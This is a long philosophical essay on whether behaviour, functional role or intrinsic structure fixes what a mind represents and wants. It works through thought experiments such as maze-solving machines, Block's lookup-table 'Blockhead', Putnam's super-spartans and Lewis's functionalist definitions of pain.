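# Whether behaviour or functional role can fix what a mind represents and wants, or intrinsic structure is required

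## Behaviour, functional role, internal structure and intrinsic nature

Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes one mental state a pain, another the belief that it is raining, and another the wish for a cup of coffee. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States Are Not*, frame this as a question about sameness. Two creatures, or one creature at different times, are often in the same type of psychological state, and a theory of the mind must explain what such states have in common.

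Behaviourists, who were most influential in the early and middle twentieth century, tried to explain what a creature represents and wants by what it does and would do. Functionalism was most prominent in the last third of the century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004). Functionalists looked to the causes and effects of mental states, including their effects on one another. Both schools describe a mind entirely by relations. A much older view, which goes back to the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), conflicts with both. On this view, nothing real can consist of relations alone, because relations must hold between things that have a character of their own. If Leibniz was right, a purely relational account of a mind is incomplete, though the part it leaves out may make no difference to what the mind feels, thinks or wants.

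### Two maze machines

Imagine two small wheeled machines, each in its own maze of ten by ten cells. Before each move, an overhead camera sends the machine a picture showing the walls, the machine and a piece of cheese. The machine then rolls one cell north, east, south or west, or stays put.

The searching machine copies the picture into a map in its memory, searches the map outward from its own cell until it reaches the cheese, and takes the first step of the shortest route. If two routes tie, it takes the one whose first step comes first clockwise from north. If walls cut off the cheese, the machine stays where it is.

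The table machine has no map and does no searching. It turns the picture into a number, looks up that number in a very long list, and makes the move given there. An engineer filled in the list beforehand by working out what the searching machine would do with every possible picture, so the two machines make the same move in any maze.

A maze of this size has 180 places where an inner wall may or may not stand, and 9,900 ways to put the machine and the cheese in different cells. The table would therefore need about 1.5 × 10^58 rows, more than ten times the number of atoms in the Sun, so nobody will build the table machine, and it serves only as a thought experiment. The number of rows is still finite, and Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that the same holds for a creature with senses like ours. If we divide every sensory signal into fine enough steps, only finitely many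 sequences of stimulation can occur in a given time, and in principle a table could list a response to each. Block used a machine of this kind to argue against behaviourism about intelligence. The maze machines are used here only to hold behaviour constant while internal structure varies.

### Four levels of description

The two machines share a policy. In reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn from rewards, a policy is the rule that maps the situations an agent perceives to the actions it takes (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The same policy may be stored in a lookup table or computed by a long search. A complete policy covers every possible input, including those that never occur, and gives the probability of each action where the agent acts partly at random. A behavioural specification of a mental state defines it by the outputs a system gives,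 or would give, in response to every possible input.

The condition "every possible input" is stronger than it may seem. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two players of noughts and crosses. One works out its best move from the board and the rules, and the other looks its move up in a table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player then adapts, but the table player keeps making rows of three. The two players never had the same complete policy, because the rules are among the searching player's inputs and the table has no entries for the reversed rules. Similarly, if the searching maze machine had a lamp that sent it away from the cheese when lit, the table machine's list would need to be twice as long to match its behaviour.

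A functional specification identifies a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on functionalism uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, and, if no stronger desire conflicts, wincing or moaning. Whatever physical state plays this role in a given creature is the realizer of pain in that creature. The realizer might be a kind of nerve activity in humans and a silicon-based state in an imagined Martian.

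The searching machine's map has a fairly rich role of this sort. The camera sets the map, and the map and the marked position of the cheese together produce a route, which produces a move. Nothing in the table machine has that role, since its row number leads only to a move. So a functional specification can distinguish the two machines even though no behavioural specification can. But it must describe the roles in enough detail, because both machines have some state that the picture causes and that causes the move.

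Internal structure is the parts and processes inside a system and how they connect. Two machines might both have a map with the role just described but differ in structure. One might store the map as charges on a chip and the other as pegs in a brass board, or one might search outward evenly while the other traces each route to its end before comparing them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on how the insides of an agent relate to its conduct, also uses a maze-solver to show that good rules of thumb and a systematic search can produce the same moves, so the moves alone may not reveal which method produced them. Functional role and internal structure have no sharp border between them and differ mostly in how much detail they describe.

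Damage to the machines shows a sharper difference between internal structure and policy. If we jam the searching machine's memory so that one wall never registers on the map, the machine will run into that wall from many different positions, whereas misprinting one row of the table changes exactly one move. We can't predict this difference from the policy the machines shared, because that policy covers changes to the input but not damage to the mechanism.

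The last level is the absolutely intrinsic nature of a system's parts, meaning what they are like apart from all their relations. Even with a complete diagram of the searching machine, showing every particle and what it does to the others, Leibniz would still ask what the particles are in themselves, because the diagram would describe only their relations.

Internal structure, together with the laws of nature, fixes the functional roles, and the roles in full detail fix the policy. Anyone who thinks that a policy settles what a machine wants must therefore accept that its internal structure settles it too, and the dispute is over how much less than the full structure would be enough. Intrinsic nature doesn't fix the structure, because what the parts are like in themselves leaves open how they are arranged. Someone who thinks that intrinsic nature matters therefore has to add it to the structure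 rather than substitute it.

### Two readings of "intrinsic structure"

People who find behaviour insufficient often say that a mind needs the right intrinsic structure, and the phrase covers two very different demands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) explains that, in ordinary philosophical use, a thing has its intrinsic properties purely because of the way it is, and its extrinsic properties because of how it stands to other things. Mass is the standard example of an intrinsic property, and weight of an extrinsic one. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a test based on duplicates. A perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, but may differ in its extrinsic ones if its surroundings are different. For example, a duplicate of an uncle need not be an uncle. Lewis counted internal structure as intrinsic, and his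 test supports this, since a duplicate of the searching machine would have a map store connected to its wheels in any surroundings.

Internal structure can be intrinsic and still involve relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article warns against treating "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic", and gives the example of having longer legs than arms. This is a relation between parts of a person, yet most people seem to have it purely because of how they are. Similarly, the searching machine's wiring consists of relations between its parts, but it is intrinsic because the machine has it regardless of its surroundings.

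Pereboom (2010), in *Structuralism, Anti-Structuralism and Objectivity*, adopts Kant's distinction between comparatively and absolutely intrinsic properties. A comparatively intrinsic property of a whole reduces to purely relational properties of its parts, and an absolutely intrinsic property does not. Leibniz demanded absolutely intrinsic properties. Internal structure, as such, is at most comparatively intrinsic.

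A good enough wiring diagram meets the modest demand to look inside, but no wiring diagram could meet Leibniz's demand. Arguments for the modest demand lend Leibniz very little support. If the table machine seems to lack something that the searching machine has, the obvious candidates are the map and the search, which are arrangements of parts. It hardly matters whether the pegs are brass, let alone what brass is in itself. Nor would refuting Leibniz save behaviourism. Pereboom calls a theory structuralist if it describes its objects only by their relations and claims to be complete. He counts a standard form of functionalism as structuralist, and a theory that added every detail of the wiring and nothing else would be structuralist too.

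### Fixing and finding out

Whether the facts at some level settle what a creature thinks or wants is a separate question from whether an observer could work it out from those facts. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) distinguishes the two clearly. He imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system (his movements, the particles that compose him, his history, what would have happened had things been otherwise) but nothing yet about his beliefs, desires or the meanings of his words, and asks how we could get from the first to the second. Lewis is not interested in how an investigator would actually do this. He uses the all-knowing investigator to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" He presupposes that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean.

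At any level, facts of one kind fix facts of another if no two possible cases could be alike in the first and differ in the second. To show that policies don't fix goals, for example, one needs two possible systems with the same policy but different goals.

An observer's failure to find something out does not supply such a pair. Someone who watches a maze machine for a week, at a move a second, sees about 600,000 moves out of 1.5 × 10^58. That is too few to learn the policy and infer a goal from it, but the policy may still determine the goal. Even an observer who knew the whole policy might be unable to tell which of the two machines was in the maze. This shows that the policy does not fix internal structure, because the two machines have the same policy but different structures. It shows nothing about goals unless goals depend on internal structure, which is the point in dispute.

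Behaviour can tell us a great deal about a system's internal structure, even though it doesn't fix that structure. If a toy-sized machine copes with a few thousand unfamiliar mazes, that is very good evidence that it somehow computes its route, because we know enough about size and storage to say that it can't be holding the full lookup table.

At Leibniz's level, we should also distinguish, as Pereboom does, between what any competent inquirer could come to know and what exists independently of how anyone perceives or conceives it. Even if nobody ever learns what particles are like in themselves, they may still have such a nature, and minds may depend on it.

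There may also be no fact about which of two things a system wants. The searching machine could be described as wanting the cheese or as wanting to reach the yellow patch in the picture, and both descriptions fit every move it could make. That doesn't prove that some deeper fact decides between them, because the answer may be indeterminate. Lewis says that where the physical facts stop determining an answer, "there indeterminacy begins." If two interpretations of Karl are equally correct, they are equally correct for his duplicate, so the duplicates still don't differ.

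### Experience, content and goals

"Mind" covers several things, and there is no reason to assume in advance that the same level fixes them all.

Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience, such as the hurt of a burn or the look of yellow. It is less obviously a matter of relations than anything else in the mind, because a pain seems to have its quality when it is felt, whatever it leads to. According to Pereboom, Kant thought Leibniz came to believe that reality consists of mind-like things because the only absolutely intrinsic properties we can conceive of are those we find in our own inner life. Whether or not this is fair to Leibniz, it helps explain why Leibniz's demand for intrinsic properties is more persuasive for experience than for anything else in the mind. A functionalist will reply that how an experience seems to the person having it is a poor guide to what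 it is.

Mental content is what a mental state represents, such as the proposition someone believes or the outcome someone wants. Even a complete account of a thinker's insides may not be enough to fix it. If an exact duplicate of the searching machine were put in an exact duplicate of its maze across town, the two machines would match to the last particle, but each would have a map of a different maze. Individualism is the view that a thinker's intrinsic properties fix the content of the thinker's attitudes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article names Tyler Burge as an opponent. If Burge is right, looking inside leaves out relations to the surroundings, which is nearly the reverse of Leibniz's complaint. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had framed his problem too individualistically, and that facts about Karl alone would be the right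 place to start only if Karl were one of a kind. An individualist can answer that the two maps share a layout, and that the machines steer by that layout.

Goals, the outcomes an agent acts to bring about, look like the best case for the view that behaviour fixes what a mind wants. Shah observes that when we say an agent is pursuing a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances. "It is after the cheese" predicts the behaviour of both maze machines equally well in every circumstance their inputs can register, yet many people will hesitate to say it of the table machine. Their hesitation may be a prejudice about mechanisms. If it isn't, having a goal requires something internal, which is far more plausibly a search or a representation of the cheese than the intrinsic nature of the machine's particles.

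The puzzle about content also applies to goals, however. To want cheese is to be in a state that is about cheese. So even if behaviour settles that a machine wants something, we may still need facts about its surroundings or its past to settle that it wants cheese and not a yellow patch in a picture.

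## Defining mental states by behaviour

Logical behaviourism is the thesis that mental words can be defined in terms of behavioural dispositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Henry has a toothache" would mean roughly that Henry is disposed, other things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw. A disposition concerns what would happen in certain conditions, so a glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, Henry can have a toothache while sitting quietly, so long as he would moan if somebody pressed on the tooth. Logical behaviourists hold that a full description of what Henry would do in every circumstance settles whether his tooth hurts.

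Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traces the idea of defining mental states by behaviour to the Vienna positivists of about 1930, who took Bertrand Russell's treatment of numbers as their model. Russell identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets, so that arithmetic could go on as before without numbers as extra objects. The positivists hoped to keep talk of pains and beliefs in the same way, without the private mental items that such talk seems to name. Logicians had worked out the reduction of arithmetic in detail, but Putnam points out that nobody ever did this for the mind.

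The German philosopher Carl Hempel argued in *The Logical Analysis of Psychology* (1935) that a sentence like "Otto has a toothache" must be equivalent to some sentence in the language of physics. Physics covers more than overt behaviour, so his version was broader than strict behaviourism. Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), stayed closer to ordinary conduct. He described believing that the ice is dangerously thin as being ready to say so, to object when others deny it, to skate warily, and to dwell on imagined disasters. A strict behaviourist could not accept this whole list, because imagining a disaster is not overt behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* also warns against assuming that Ryle aimed to give definitions, an assumption that encourages people to call him a behaviourist.

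### The appeal of the view

Ryle attacked the picture of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", a non-physical thing that only its owner can observe and that moves the body. The Philosophers' Magazine objects that it is hard to see how something intrinsically non-physical could affect a physical body. If a belief is a disposition to behave, nothing non-physical has to move the body, and other people can find out what someone believes by watching and listening.

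Another argument, which Place (1999) reconstructs in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, was based on how children learn language. They learn words from people who show them what the words apply to. If "pain" named something that only the sufferer could detect, no adult could show a child an instance of it or correct the child's mistakes. Mental words must therefore get their meaning from something public, and behaviour is the obvious candidate.

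As Putnam explains, behaviourists agreed with dualists that events in the brain have nothing to do with what we mean by "pain", and with materialists that there is no immaterial mind. Philosophers could therefore hope to settle what a pain is without waiting for brain research.

The British philosopher Peter Geach thought this hope absurd. In *Mental Acts* (1957) he imagined telling a physicist not to look for any actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, and to be content with a list of what each would do. Place answers that Ryle was explaining what dispositional statements mean, and left scientists to explain why they are true. That seems a fair defence. A behaviourist can accept that Henry's moaning has causes in his nerves, but denies that those causes matter to whether Henry is in pain, except through what they would lead him to do.

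### The circle of belief and desire

Geach and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm both published an objection in 1957 that many philosophers regard as decisive. Suppose we define Ann's belief that it will rain as a disposition to take an umbrella when she goes out. Ann might expect rain and still leave the umbrella at home because she likes getting wet. Geach's own example is Dr Johnson, who went to Uttoxeter marketplace to do penance and may have stood there bareheaded waiting for a shower. Someone who didn't know he wanted to do penance could not have recognised this as the behaviour of a man expecting rain. So the definition has to say that Ann is disposed to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry.

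The definition contains the word "wants", which the behaviourist must also translate. We might say that wanting to stay dry is being disposed to take an umbrella. But wanting to stay dry will lead Ann to take one only if she believes it will rain. (Place notes that Geach made only the point about wants, and that others added the point about beliefs.) If we substitute the second definition into the first, we define Ann's belief in terms of itself. Choosing different behaviour doesn't help. In Block's example, someone who wants an ice cream will reach for the cone only if he doesn't think it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, and only if he has no stronger wish, such as not to owe anybody a favour.

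Place thinks that beliefs and desires can still be dispositions, and compares them with the quantities in Ohm's law. We can't predict the current in a wire from the voltage or the resistance alone, only from both together, but nobody concludes that resistance isn't a real dispositional property. The comparison shows that a disposition may have a definite effect only in combination with something else. It helps less with defining beliefs and desires by behaviour, because an electroscope can show a voltage between two points when no current is flowing, whereas no behaviour of Ann's reveals her belief independently of what she wants. Even her saying "I think it's going to rain" is evidence of the belief only if she wants to tell the truth.

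The circle rules out defining mental states one at a time by behaviour. Functionalists avoid it by defining all of them at once. Behaviour could still fix what Ann thinks and wants, since her complete policy might settle all her beliefs and desires together even if no part of it settles any one of them. To refute this, we need two possible creatures with the same policy but different minds.

### Pain that never shows

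Putnam tried to describe creatures who feel pain without the behaviour that normally goes with it. His "super-spartans" have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince, scream, sweat or clench their fists, however much something hurts. They will admit to being in agony, but in a pleasant and even voice. To answer the objection that their children would still cry, Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing their parents' ideology. A behaviourist could still point to what super-spartans say about their pain, so Putnam also imagines "super-super-spartans", who have given up even talking about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking privately that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and that he mustn't because it would disgrace his family.

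If this story is consistent, "he is in pain" doesn't imply anything about behaviour, not even about what people in pain normally do. Putnam compares pain with a disease. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, but after they found the virus they could say that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The disease was the cause of the symptoms, and we can't define a cause as a collection of its effects.

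The behaviourist's best answer appeals to further dispositions. A super-spartan who gave up his ideals would scream like anybody else, whereas a creature that felt nothing would not. Putnam considers such a convert and argues that it would be absurd for the whole species' capacity for pain to depend on our having met him. But a behaviourist who counts what people *would* do can agree with Putnam, because the disposition to scream after conversion exists even if nobody is ever converted.

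The disposition is hard to state without mentioning a mental state. "He would scream if he stopped thinking it shameful" mentions a belief, which makes the definition circular. The behaviourist can instead list the sights and sounds that would convert the man, without saying what they would do to his beliefs. That list is part of the man's policy, so the answer works against any super-spartan whom some possible course of experience would convert. Putnam needs a super-spartan whom nothing would ever convert, and a creature with exactly the same policy that feels nothing when burned. The pair is strange, because the super-spartan's resolve must be one that no argument, drink or surprise could weaken, but it is hard to find a contradiction in it.

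Some behaviourists would call the supposed difference between the two meaningless because nobody could test which was in pain. Putnam replies that only behavioural tests are ruled out. Suppose human brains gave off waves that a simple code turned into English sentences, and the sentences matched what people were thinking. If the same code turned the waves from a super-super-spartan's brain into coherent complaints about pain, we would have excellent evidence that he was suffering. Putnam likens this to detecting cadmium in the Sun from lines in its light without heating cadmium there to check. The test examines only the workings of the brain, and further evidence could overturn its conclusion, as with any scientific inference.

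*Some objections to behaviorism*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, asks why an imaginary people such as the super-spartans should count against behaviourism about *us*. They do because logical behaviourism is a claim about meaning. If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", there can't be a married bachelor even in a story. Likewise, if "pain" means a disposition to behave, there can't be an unconvertible super-spartan even in a story.

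### Block's lookup machine

In *Behaviorism revisited*, Block (2001) called behaviourism "a dead doctrine". But in 1981, when he made his best-known attack on it, he thought the standard objections did not refute one version of it. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than average.

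The version of behaviourism that Block sets out to refute is based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block removes the judge, because a judge may be gullible or prejudiced, and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, has the capacity without being disposed to use it. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

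1. If this definition is right, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to every sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so only finitely many hour-long conversations exist in which one party always responds sensibly.
3. A large team could in principle write them all down and store them in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.
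4. This machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever the interrogator types in the hour.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

Block suggests that the team give the machine a consistent personality by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. He also describes a machine that needs less storage because it holds a branching tree with only one reply to each possible remark.

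Either version would be enormous. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30^1,000, or about 10^1,477, possible strings of 1,000 characters, and 1,000 characters is less than 200 words. The store needs only the strings in which the machine's half of the conversation makes sense, but the interrogator may type anything. If the interrogator types half of the characters and the machine keeps only one reply to each remark, it must still store 30^500 conversations, or about 10^739, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's estimate for an hour of grammatical and meaningful conversation is 10^1,500, though he admits that this figure is partly arbitrary.

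### Replies to the lookup machine

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a thing. Block answers that his opponent has made a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single consistent counterexample refutes such a claim, just as a single consistent super-spartan would. If the opponent replies that the claim was empirical, Block asks what evidence supports it.

A more careful opponent might build the size limit into the definition of intelligence, making it the capacity to respond sensibly *without* a store or search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Daniel Dennett told Block that he held a view like this. The definition excludes the lookup machine, and it probably explains why we are right to credit real talkers with thought. But it restricts how the responses are produced internally, so anyone who adopts it has accepted Block's conclusion.

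Another reply is that the answers do come from intelligence, that of the programmers. Block agrees, and takes this as a reason to deny that the machine has any intelligence of its own. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun years ago. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and who need not be good at chess. A machine equipped to learn and solve problems would work out answers that none of its makers had thought of, so the reply doesn't apply equally to every machine that people design. If it did, it would damage Block's argument.

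Block remarks in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it. So the machine is unintelligent because it does so little with what the interrogator types, not because of how it was made.

The time-limit objection is that a machine with an hour's worth of conversation can't respond in the second hour, when a person would carry on, so the two don't have the same policy. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. His opponent may say that a person could go on for ever if given unlimited memory and freedom from boredom and death. Perhaps so, but a behaviourist isn't entitled to define intelligence by what would happen if we altered the person's insides.

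In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a robot, now known as Blockhead, that has a longer table. The table lists every pattern of light, pressure and so on that could reach the body of a man named Jones over 150 years, and what Jones would do in response. Jones and his Blockhead twin have the same policy over any life Jones could lead.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues that Blockhead lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the processes behind it. The typing version does have odd gaps. It can't discuss this week's news unless somebody updates it, although Block points out that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years may still be intelligent. A version whose table covers all of Jones's senses has no such gaps, because the table includes his response to this morning's newspaper. Anyone who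 thinks the fault is always in the behaviour has to find something that Jones would do and this version would not.

The behaviourist can therefore deny that the machine is unintelligent. The claim that it is unintelligent rests on intuition, and we may be picturing a filing cabinet when the machine would be vastly larger than the universe. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the intuition extends a judgement we make in ordinary cases. Someone who can give square roots only by looking them up in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is, and a longer table wouldn't change that.

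Their diagnosis is that Blockhead has no train of thought in which earlier thoughts help to produce later ones. A person's thoughts on Tuesday depend on their thoughts on Monday and on what has happened since. In Blockhead, Monday's events determine only which part of the table is in use on Tuesday. They do not affect what is written there, because the table was complete before Jones's twin took its first step.

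The diagnosis may not cover every case. Block also describes a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and moves a robot as you would move. Its later states depend on its earlier ones in great detail, yet he suspects that it isn't thinking either. He admits he hasn't argued for this properly and intuitions about such devices are easy to manipulate. His main argument doesn't depend on this suspicion, because he claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is not intelligent. He allows that Martians could think by methods quite unlike ours.

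If the argument succeeds, Jones and Blockhead have the same policy but only Jones thinks, which makes them the pair that the circularity objection lacked. Behaviour then can't determine whether a system is intelligent, or presumably whether it has any belief or desire that only a thinker can have. Whether a system could pursue a goal without thinking is a separate question. Blockhead lacks a certain organisation of causes and effects, which is a matter of internal structure, so the example supports Leibniz's demand no more than the maze machines did.

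## Defining mental states by functional role

Ann's belief that it would rain and her wish to stay dry can't be defined separately. Functionalists accept this and define the two together. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* introduces the idea with a drinks machine simple enough that we can write down everything it would do.

### A machine with two states

The machine sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two internal states, S1 and S2.

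| Coin | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes into S2 | Gives a Coke, goes into S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes into S1 |

We know what nickels, dimes and Cokes are without the table, but we know S1 and S2 only through the roles it gives them. In S1, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and puts the machine into S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel, and either coin puts the machine into S1. S2 might be a raised lever in one machine and a charge on a capacitor in another. Block remarks that even a non-physical state would qualify if it had the right connections. He suggests thinking of S1 as a desire for a dime and S2 as a desire for a nickel, though he adds that no functionalist believes a Coke machine desires anything.

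In the 1960s Putnam proposed that a mind is a machine of this kind, but with a far longer table and with probabilities in place of fixed outcomes. Such a machine is in only one of its table's states at a time, whereas Ann can expect rain, want to stay dry and have a headache at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each state in the table is a total state of the system, so most functionalists now prefer a method developed by Lewis, which defines many separate states together.

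### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972) begins *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a detective story. A detective tells the household assembled in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The household can follow the story even though the three names are new to them. The detective could instead have begun, "There are three people, X, Y and Z, such that...", which would have turned the names into variables. Logicians call this version the Ramsey sentence of the story, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If the household then discovers that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other trio, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

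We can treat "pain" and "worry" as the detective treated his three names. Here is a theory of pain in three sentences, based on an example of Block's:

- Skin damage causes pain.
- Pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch".
- Worry causes a wrinkled brow.

To define pain, we first join the sentences and replace the two mental names with variables: skin damage causes *x*, *x* causes *y* and a cry of "ouch", and *y* causes a wrinkled brow. Next we add "there are states *x* and *y* such that" at the front, which gives the Ramsey sentence. In logical notation, with D for skin damage, O for the cry and W for the wrinkled brow, it is:

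∃*x* ∃*y* (D causes *x* & *x* causes *y* & *x* causes O & *y* causes W)

Someone is then in pain if and only if there are states *x* and *y* related in this way and the person is in *x*. The definition of worry is the same, except that it ends "and the person is in *y*". Lewis also requires that only one pair of states fit. If several did, "pain" would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He allows small errors, though. If the detective gets the time of the bomb slightly wrong, "X" still names the person whom the story nearly fits.

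Neither definition contains the word "pain" or "worry", so the circularity is gone. The method is rather like solving a pair of equations. We can't find *x* from either *x* + *y* = 10 or *x* − *y* = 2 alone without knowing *y*, but together they give *x* = 6 and *y* = 4.

The definition keeps the words for inputs and outputs ("skin damage", "ouch", "wrinkled brow") and the word "causes". Lewis requires only that we already understand these words, not that they refer to things we can observe. But none of them may presuppose a mind. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong warned that the definition would become circular again if "behaviour" meant purposeful action, so the outputs have to be physical movements and sounds. If we also replaced "causes" with a variable, the definition would require only some unnamed relation between things, and critics argue that almost anything satisfies such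 a definition.

Block observes that we could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two states connected as the three sentences require, and that the machine would feel no pain. Functionalists can agree, because they claim that *some* theory, presumably a very long one, would include everything that matters.

### Common sense or psychology

Lewis wants to take the longer theory from common sense. He would collect the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and movements cause one another, keeping only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A few may be false, so a creature's states need to fit only most of them.

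Lewis defends this with a story borrowed from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In the story, our ancestors spoke only of outward things, stimuli and responses until a genius introduced the idea of mental states to explain why people behave as they do. Lewis admits that this never happened, but he hypothesises that our mental words mean what they would have meant if it had. He has not tested the hypothesis, but he points out that it would explain why so many philosophers found Ryle's behaviourism plausible. The link between pain and wincing would be close to true by definition, as the behaviourists thought, even though pain causes the wincing and is not the wincing itself.

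Block thinks the step from names to variables needs a better defence. Even if we all agree to define pain as the cause of worry and worry as the effect of pain, we have not agreed to define pain as the cause of *something or other*, because "worry" in our definition was a mental word with its usual meaning. He also argues that common sense contains too little information. Wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin at once, but few people know what produces it or what effects it has. If two such tastes differ in ways that no platitude covers, Lewis's method will give them the same definition. Loosening the definition to allow for false platitudes may make this worse, since more pairs of states will then fit the same description. A defender can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that common sense includes what people would recognise after careful questioning, such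 as that one shade of orange is more like red than another.

The alternative is to take the theory from scientific psychology, a view that Block calls psychofunctionalism. Psychologists may be able to distinguish depression from sadness or listlessness where common sense does not. They can also find out by research where the inputs and outputs are. Block imagines surgeons who take out people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio. If an accident destroys a body during the cleaning, its brain could presumably go on thinking if it were connected to artificial senses. The platitudes about bodily behaviour don't fit this brain, but a psychologist could count the signals in its nerves as its outputs. But a more detailed theory fits fewer creatures. It might not fit a Martian who fears and remembers much as we do, but by somewhat different processes.

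### Role and realizer

Philosophers usually suppose, as an example, that activity in nerve cells called C-fibres plays the role of pain in human beings. Is pain that activity, or is it the more abstract state of having something that plays the role? Similarly, does "S2" in the drinks machine name the raised lever, or a state that the machine with the lever shares with the machine that uses a capacitor?

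Lewis identified a mental state with the realizer of its causal role. On his view, pain is by definition whatever occupies a certain causal role. If physiologists discover that C-fibre activity occupies that role, it follows logically that pain is C-fibre activity, just as it followed that X was Plum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he called his view an identity theory, meaning a theory on which mental states are physical states, although it inspired the kind of functionalism that analyses the meanings of mental words.

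Role functionalists identify pain with the abstract state of having some state that plays the pain role, so human beings and Martians can share the same pain. They then have to explain how pain causes wincing. If C-fibre activity is enough to cause it, the abstract state seems to contribute nothing. One reply is that a cause is something on which the effect depends, and that wincing depends on having a state with that role as much as on having active C-fibres. Realizer functionalists avoid the problem by identifying pain with the state that plays the role, but for them human and Martian pain are different states with the same role. On both views, relations determine what counts as pain. C-fibre activity qualifies because of its causes and effects, and would not qualify in a creature in which it caused only hunger.

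### Martians and madmen

Functionalists call a mental state multiply realizable if different physical states can play its role in different creatures. Many of them cite multiple realizability as their main reason for rejecting the older identity theory, which equates each type of mental state with one type of brain state in every creature that has it. Block calls a theory "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them, and "liberal" if it grants minds to things that don't. A theory that equates pain with C-fibre activity is chauvinist about any Martian who feels pain without C-fibres.

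A variety of materials is not enough for the argument, because different materials can share a physical property. Wood and glass, for example, can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average energy of motion. Block argues that no physical property seems to be shared by all the levers, capacitors and other devices that could serve as S2, and he challenges his opponents to think of one.

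Some recent philosophers reply that neuroscientists already group brain states fairly broadly, and that few existing animals combine our functional organisation with a very different physical make-up. Others suggest that hormones and the rest of the body help play the roles once assigned to nerve signals alone, which would make functional duplicates of us even rarer. These replies weaken the claim that multiple realization is common, but they don't show that it is impossible, and a claim about what pain *is* must also cover possible cases.

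Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) describes two unusual cases of pain. His Martian reacts to injury as we do, but his pain consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet. His madman is human and has the same kind of nerve activity as other people in pain, but his pain is caused by exercise on an empty stomach, turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. He doesn't want it to stop. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out the resulting dilemma. Identity theorists can't accept that the Martian is in pain, because he has the wrong physical state, and functionalists can't accept that the madman is, because his state has the wrong causes and effects.

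Lewis wanted to allow that both the madman and the Martian can be in pain, so he made pain relative to a population. Someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the pain role in the appropriate population. For the madman, that population is human beings, and in most of them his kind of nerve activity plays the pain role. For the Martian, it is other Martians. The blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) describes this as a path between a "flat-footed" functionalism and an equally flat-footed identity theory.

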